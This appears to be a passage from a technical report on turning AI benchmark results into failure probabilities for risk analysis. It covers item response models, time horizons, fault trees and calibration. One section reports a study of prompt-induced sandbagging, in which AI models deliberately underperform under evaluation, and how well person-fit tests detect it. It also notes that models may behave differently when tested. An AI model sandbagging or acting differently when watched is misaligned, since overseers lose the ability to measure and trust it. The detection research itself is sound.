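An operating profile usually includes tasks for which nobody has any results. The analyst then has to predict their difficulty from the tasks themselves.

For ordinary benchmark questions, the text alone can give a useful estimate of difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted Rasch models to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets containing 217,268 questions. It also converted each question's text to an embedding and trained a linear formula to predict difficulty from it. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. On held-out answers, the ordinary Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.83, and the version with predicted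 difficulties came close.

The difficulty of agents' tasks is harder to judge from their wording. *Agent psychometrics* fits a Rasch model to agents' results on each of four coding benchmarks, then uses regression to predict the fitted difficulties from task features. These include an embedding and 15 ratings by language models, such as how complex the required fix is and how easily someone could verify it. The table shows the AUC on held-out tasks. The first column of results is for predictions from each agent's average success rate alone. The last is an upper bound, for predictions from difficulties fitted to all the results, including those on the held-out tasks.

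| Benchmark | Agent's average | Predicted difficulty | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Predictions for a new benchmark were less accurate. The best AUC after training on the other three benchmarks was 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. This test is more relevant to a company whose tasks differ from those in any benchmark.

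Some of the accuracy also depends on the reference solutions and grading tests, which a company won't have for a real task before someone has done it. With only the problem statement and the state of the code repository, the AUC from the ratings was between 0.71 and 0.80. On GSO, adding just the reference solution raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77.

The agent's ability is easier to predict when its language model and scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data, even if never together. For such new pairings, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, close to the upper bound. In a further test on SWE-bench Verified, the ability predicted before the agent had attempted any tasks was off by 0.79 on average. That is about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks, but it still makes the predicted odds of failure wrong by a factor of about 2.

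AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every predicted failure probability by ten would leave it unchanged. A high AUC therefore doesn't make the predictions usable as failure probabilities. A risk analyst needs to know how large the error is on the difficulty scale.

Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, report that size for three sets of questions. They first estimated difficulties from the answers of thousands of language models. A language model then compared easy and hard questions and proposed explanations for the difference, such as having to work out a rate instead of applying one. The best explanations became features in a regression. On held-out questions, the results were:

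| Dataset | Share of variance explained | Typical error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| BBH-structured (logic puzzles) | 58% | 0.76 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37% | 1.44 |
| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 9% | 1.60 |

Cui and colleagues also edited questions from the first two datasets to add or remove the features. Average accuracy moved 15 to 32 percentage points in the expected direction. This suggests that the features partly cause the difficulty, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more when the mix of tasks changes. The Winogrande result shows that some kinds of task may have few features that help predict difficulty.

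The failure probability has to include the prediction error, for the same reason that averaging comes last. Suppose the predicted log-odds of failure for a new task are -4, which is a probability of 1.8%, and the prediction error is normally distributed with the GSM8K standard deviation of 1.44. Moving one standard deviation either way gives 0.4% and 7.2%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 4.2%, more than twice the 1.8%. With the smaller BBH error, the average would be 2.3%.

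The effect on retries is far larger, because both attempts face the same unknown difficulty. Squaring 1.8% gives a 0.03% chance that two attempts both fail. Averaging the squared probability over the GSM8K error gives 0.63%, nearly 20 times as much. *Agent psychometrics* uses the predicted difficulty in the Rasch formula without including its error. This matters little for ranking outcomes, but an analyst who copied the method would understate low failure rates.

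### Uncertainty in the fitted numbers

Ability and condition effects are estimates too. The usual way to carry their uncertainty through is simulation:

1. Draw one plausible set of abilities, difficulties and condition effects from the fitted model.
2. Calculate the failure probability for every task in the profile and average them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and look at the spread of the averages.

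The draws must keep the correlations between the estimates, such as the negative correlation between the effects of long context and many documents in the earlier example.

Suppose only the refund agent's ability is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.5. The average failure rate over the draws is 12.8%, barely above the original 12.4%. But a 95% interval for ability extends about one unit either way, which gives failure rates from 5.6% to 22.7%. An analyst calculating expected losses needs the average, while someone deciding whether to release the agent would also want to know that the rate could be above 20%.

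If errors in the predicted difficulty of single tasks are independent, then over a year's work the tasks that turn out harder than predicted are offset by others that turn out easier, and the total number of failures is fairly predictable. But an error in the estimated ability affects every task in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over more tasks.

### Event trees and fault trees

A risk analysis usually combines the agent's failures with those of other safeguards. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a fraudulent refund request, and branches on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the harm and traces it back to combinations of failures. An AND gate requires all the failures below it, and an OR gate requires only one.

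Suppose two agents check each request, find the same requests hard, and release money only if both fail. If the analyst enters each agent's average failure probability of 6.1% into an AND gate, the result is again 0.37% instead of 0.71%. To avoid this, the analyst can split the event tree by kind of request first, use 0.25% for both agents on the routine branch and 11.9% for both on the hard branch, and average across the branches at the end. Conditions that affect several safeguards need their own branches for the same reason.

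OR gates are less sensitive to the independence assumption. If either agent's failure were enough to lose money, assuming independence would give a probability of 11.8%, while the correct figure would be 11.5%.

Uncertain parameters can also make failures in different parts of a tree correlated. Suppose an agent's failure probability is either 1% or 19%, and the analyst considers both equally likely. If the agent appears twice under an AND gate, its failure probability is the same in both places, so the probability that it fails in both is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or about 1.8%. Squaring the average failure probability of 10% would give only 1%. In a simulation, the analyst can account for the correlation by using the same draw of the agent's ability throughout the tree in each run.

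### Benchmark results in published AI risk analyses

The research organisation SaferAI and the AI security company Irregular have published methods for using benchmark results in risk analysis. Both order tasks by difficulty. Neither fits a latent-difficulty model in these works, though another analysis may. Their methods mainly concern misuse, where the dangerous event is an attacker's success and a more capable AI model makes that success more likely.

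SaferAI relies on experts to turn benchmark results into probabilities. In a pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts saw five tasks from CyBench in turn, each time assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve. The assumed probability without AI was 25%. The experts' estimates implied a probability of 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of CyBench.

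Seven experts finished the exercise, and the results exclude two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two discussion groups, which disagreed widely. For the second-hardest task, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The first group saw the harder challenges as close to real malware development, while the second saw them as isolated puzzles that provide little evidence about a messy real attack.

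*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage. It does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for cyber risk.

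An attack succeeds only if every step does. For each step, the experts estimate the probability of success, given that the previous step succeeded and given the hardest benchmark task the AI model can solve. Murray and colleagues note that the benchmark result helps to explain why success at one step goes with success at another, as ability does in item response theory. To avoid double counting, they sometimes leave out the step of evading defences, or set its success to 100%, when the other steps' probabilities already include it. In the simulation, they draw all the numbers from one expert at a time, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

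However, their formula assumes that when an attacker can use any of several techniques, each succeeds independently of the others. Suppose each of two techniques works on 90% of weakly defended targets and 10% of well-defended ones, and half the targets are of each kind. The formula gives a 75% chance that at least one works, but the true figure is 59%. Splitting the targets by strength of defence would correct this error, just as splitting requests by difficulty does for the refund agent.

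Expert estimates take a lot of effort to collect. The ransomware model alone required 50 from each of nine experts, in two rounds. For the other attacks, Murray and colleagues had a language model make the estimates, using five invented expert profiles. For ransomware, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions at this stage.

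A latent-difficulty model could improve how Murray and colleagues summarise benchmark results. Describing an AI model by the hardest task it solved suggests that it can also solve every easier task, which they acknowledge is often untrue. For BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, they rank the tasks by difficulty and add up the ranks of those the AI model solved. They then count how many tasks, starting from the easiest, have ranks that add up to just below that total. An AI model that solved the tasks ranked 2, 5 and 9 has a total of 16. Since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, it counts as able to solve the first five tasks, although it failed three of them. A fitted latent-difficulty model would instead estimate the AI model's ability, with a margin of error, and its probability of success at each level of difficulty. It would not settle the disagreement in the pilot about whether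 hacking challenges resemble real attacks.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* converts test results into a capability level, not a probability of harm. The evaluator plots the AI model's success rate against task difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses a chosen threshold, such as 10%. That difficulty becomes the capability level, which the evaluator compares with the capabilities that a particular attack requires. A low threshold makes sense for misuse, since an attacker may be content with an occasional success.

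Irregular accepts that reducing the curve to one number loses information. For a failure probability, the loss can be severe. Suppose two AI models have the same capability level, both succeeding 10% of the time at the same difficulty, but each extra unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds of success by 1 for the first model and by 2 for the second. On tasks four units easier, the first model fails 14% of the time and the second only 0.3%.

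## Do the probabilities hold for rare failures and untested conditions?

When an agent succeeds on most of its tasks, its failure probability comes from the far end of the fitted curve, where the data include few failures. Two curves that agree in the middle can differ there by a factor of ten or more. Untested conditions cause a similar problem, because the analyst has no results to estimate their effects from.

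### A 99% horizon of seven seconds

On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement, which the forum page *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

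horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1/p - 1)^(1/slope)

The two published horizons imply a slope of 0.585. With that slope, the horizon at a 99% success rate would be 289 × (1/99)^1.71 = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds. At 99.9% it would be 0.13 seconds, which is too short for a person to do anything. METR has not measured the horizon at either success rate.

Results on short tasks can't confirm the 7-second figure. The same curve implies that Opus 4.5 fails 3.5% of one-minute tasks. METR's later suite has 66 very short tasks, and even a perfect score would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 4.4%. A commenter on the forum page implies that Opus 4.5 failed at least one task shorter than a minute, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all. Those results would fit this curve and many others.

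A few failures on easy tasks can also change the whole curve. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. By the same arithmetic as before, the 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to nearly 4 minutes.

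According to a METR post (2026) by one of the time-horizon study's main authors, fitting horizons at 99% or above would require much larger and better benchmarks, with about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths and far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would appear to be zero. The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, not from a separate measurement, so an AI model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

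Analysts also disagree about the 80% horizon because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with an item response model, gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but at 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random, which is the figure a risk analyst needs. METR's own estimate was about 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method already comes closer to the random-task figure, because differences between tasks make its curve shallower. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

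### Slips on easy tasks

The Rasch model can also make an agent look too reliable on easy tasks, as the earlier example of a ceiling on success showed. For 100,000 requests whose difficulty is ten units below the refund agent's ability, it predicts about 5 failures. If the agent also fails one request in 200 for reasons unrelated to difficulty (a slip rate of 0.5%), the expected number is about 505. The Rasch model leaves out about 500 of these failures because it has no slip rate.

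METR tried a slip rate of 0.5% by multiplying every predicted success probability by 0.995. It based the rate on human reliability research, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but METR wrote that the choice "was not carefully considered". SPAR-H's base failure probability for an action is 0.1%, so studies of people leave a wide range of possible slip rates.

The four-parameter model has an upper limit for each item, but a risk analyst needs a slip rate for the agent, which would carry over to new tasks. A low limit on one item may only mean that its answer key is wrong. These limits are also hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared four item response models on each of their eight safety benchmarks, and the four-parameter model was never the best. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model, so the fitting procedure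 cannot have found the best solution. The procedure had to estimate up to about 5,000 numbers from about 170 AI models.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, saying that the neural pseudo-Siamese estimator they introduced performs best with four parameters. But they had only 12 AI models for 41,871 items, and 12 answers per item are too few to tell whether an item's upper limit is 100% or 99.5%. They mainly judged the fitted model by how accurately it predicted right and wrong answers, and a slip rate of 0.5% hardly changes that accuracy. So neither study gives an analyst a reason to set the slip rate to zero.

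### Failure rates that fall with task length

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a different kind of curve for long tasks, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. Statisticians call the failure rate per minute a hazard.

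Hamilton (2026) fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(-(task length/scale)^shape)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a shape below 1 means the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

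The table shows what each curve implies for Opus 4.5 if its 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes. All the 99% horizons are calculated from the curves rather than measured.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Logistic | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| Logistic with a 0.5% slip rate | 27 minutes | 2.3 seconds |

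The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it can't match both published horizons. The Weibull and logistic curves differ by only a factor of about three because both pass through the same two points. Ord reports that when each is fitted to all the results instead, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for seven others, and Hamilton's combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR compared curves by predicting each AI model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope is noise. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic and the version with a slip rate did about equally well. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing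 the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

A shape below 1 also doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 10% per minute on half its tasks and 1% per minute on the rest. At the start, the average hazard is 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard is 1.6%, even though the hazard on each task hasn't changed. METR's data contain large differences between tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

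### Conditions outside the tests

If the tests include long context and unfamiliar tools separately, an analyst can add their effects to predict the failure rate with both, assuming they don't interact. *Agent psychometrics* did well with this approach for new pairings of language models and scaffolds, but had to leave out any agent whose language model or scaffold was missing from the data, because the formula had no estimate of its effect.

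A severe result for a combination of conditions doesn't by itself show that they interact. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested four ways of adding typing errors to a text. Each reduced performance by no more than 40%, but all four together almost entirely prevented the AI models from understanding the text. Adding the separate effects in log-odds could predict such a result without an interaction. For example, if accuracy is 90% without errors and 70% with any one method, adding the four effects predicts an accuracy of 4%. Multiplying the 10% failure rate by a factor of 3 for each method gives 810%, so an analyst using condition factors would have to cap the estimate.

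An analyst can use a mixed model to make a rough prediction for a new tool from the effects of tools already tested. Suppose those effects average 0.4 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a task with a 2% failure rate under nominal conditions, the central estimate with a new tool is 3.0%, and the 95% range is 0.6% to 12.7%. This range is valid only if the new tool resembles the tested ones. If the tested tools were all search engines and the new one can delete files, the earlier results provide little information about it.

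Extending results from a tested condition to a more severe level is risky too. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put 10 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions. On one of its measures, the effect kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for GPT-5.5. Longer text also changed which questions were affected. The effects of different types of irrelevant text on individual questions had an average correlation of only 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. An analyst therefore can't treat "irrelevant context" as one condition with one effect on each task.

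Testing an AI model on one kind of change to a problem may reveal little about how it handles another. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, using seven kinds of change at several levels of severity. The severity at which a model broke down depended on the kind of change. All four models tested were consistently weak on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to refuse. Testing only typing errors and formatting would have missed both weaknesses.

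Failures are even harder to predict when an attacker chooses the condition. Suppose the effects of different wordings on an agent's log-odds of failure have a standard deviation of 1, and the average wording gives a failure rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings and keeps the most effective should find one about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which raises the failure rate to about 2.5%. Real attackers don't choose wordings at random, so even this estimate may be too low. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) excludes adversarial testing from its framework and says that it needs separate treatment, partly because the correct response depends on context and values.

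Multiplied condition factors have the same gaps. For an untested tool, a factor of 3 and a log-odds effect of 1.1 are both guesses. With either method, the analyst should name the runs behind each number, state which combinations of conditions those runs included, and give a range for anything that rests on judgement. A fitted model can produce some of these ranges, but they are too narrow if the formula is wrong.

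### Failures unrelated to ability

An agent may also fail at a task it can do. If it declines 3% of legitimate requests for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, greater ability won't reduce those failures. The analyst should record refusals as a separate outcome. Otherwise, the fitting procedure will treat declined requests as difficult ones.

It is a more serious problem if an AI system behaves differently when it is being tested. If every run in the response matrix is a test, every estimated ability includes the effect of testing, and the analyst can't separate the two, even with more tests of the same kind. Task and context length are confounded in the same way when one task has only short-context runs and another has only long-context runs.

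Some distorted results can be detected from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI model with ability 0 takes two items, of difficulty -3 and 3. Under the Rasch model, it has a 91% probability of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, and a 0.2% probability of the reverse, though both patterns give the same total score. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole pattern of answers is at the estimated ability, so they can flag an AI model even when its total score is ordinary.

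Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately distorts its results under evaluation. They induced it with the system prompt mentioned earlier, which asked for maximum caution. The instruction applied either to every item, only to the AI model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They used 196 HarmBench items and set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary AI models.

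| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Every item | 35% |
| Weakest category | 90% |
| Trigger phrase | 97% |

Person-fit missed most of the uniform cases because an AI model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. A second test, which compares the ability estimated from 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same AI model, caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of runs in all three groups.

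These rates come from about 30 runs per group, so the 90% detection rate has a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 97%. If one AI model in 100 sandbagged on selected items and a test had 90% detection and 10% false positives, only about 8% of the AI models it flagged would be sandbagging. The ability-shift test also needs an earlier estimate based on honest performance, because an AI model that had been equally cautious in every previous test would show no shift.

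The largest limitation is that all the sandbagging came from prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that AI models trained to vary their behaviour may be harder to catch, and that their experiments don't show whether the tests would detect a model trained to evade them. Finding no sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave the same way in use. If being tested shifted an agent's ability by 1.69, the median for uniform sandbagging, a harmful compliance rate measured at 1% would be 5.2% in ordinary use on items with a discrimination of 1.

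### Ability that changes

An ability estimate describes the version of the AI model that was tested, but a developer may update the model without changing its name. Truong and colleagues warn that frequent updates can make a single estimate out of date by the time someone reports it. They recommend estimating how ability changes over time.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a possible case of silent change. One commercial service's results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those two months earlier, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. They conclude that the behaviour behind the model's name had changed. The comparison with 2% may exaggerate the change, because results from the services they retested typically differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, which have a sensitive automatic scorer. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out, so a third of the results could change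 while the failure rate stayed the same.

An analyst can rerun a fixed set of items after every update. A short test of items that the AI model has an even chance of passing can efficiently detect a shift in ability, but it is poor at detecting slips. If an update raises the slip rate from 0.5% to 2%, a test of 40 easy items still has a 45% chance of showing no failures.

Ability can also change during a task or a long session. An agent may learn from feedback, or it may lose track of earlier instructions as its context fills. The analyst can't separate these effects from differences in difficulty using only success rates on tasks of different lengths, as the example with the two hazards showed. The analyst also needs to record when each failure happened and give the agent similar requests early and late in a session. The model can then include a separate condition effect for position in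 the session.

### Calibration on held-out combinations

Predicted failure probabilities are calibrated if, among tasks with a predicted failure rate of 5%, about 5% fail. A risk analyst should ask for this check on combinations of conditions that played no part in the fit:

1. Set aside every run for several combinations, including common ones and the most adverse.
2. Fit the model to the remaining runs and record a predicted failure rate, with a range, for each combination set aside.
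3. Compare the predicted number of failures with the actual number.

Setting aside a random tenth of all runs is a much easier test, because the remaining runs still include every combination. The analyst can repeat the same three steps with multiplied condition factors and see which method predicts better.

The check needs many runs when failures are rare. Suppose the predicted rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%. In 300 runs, the analyst would expect 3 failures. The agent has a 15% chance of producing 3 or fewer, so the error could easily go unnoticed. In 1,000 runs, the analyst would expect 10 failures, and the agent has only a 1% chance of producing 10 or fewer.

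*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares its curves partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. If an agent fails 1% of the time, predicting a 0.1% failure rate makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse than predicting the true rate. Two curves can therefore have similar Brier scores even if one predicts rare failures much better. Comparing predicted and actual failure counts among the tasks with the lowest predicted failure rates is a more direct test.

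No published study seems to have estimated condition effects for an AI agent from some combinations of conditions and then checked the predicted failure rates on others. METR measured prediction errors on task families left out of the fit, but did not vary operating conditions. *Agent psychometrics* held out pairings of language models and scaffolds, which is close to holding out combinations of conditions, but its main measure was AUC, which doesn't test calibration. Truong and colleagues note that even in human testing, researchers rarely check predictions against results collected afterwards.
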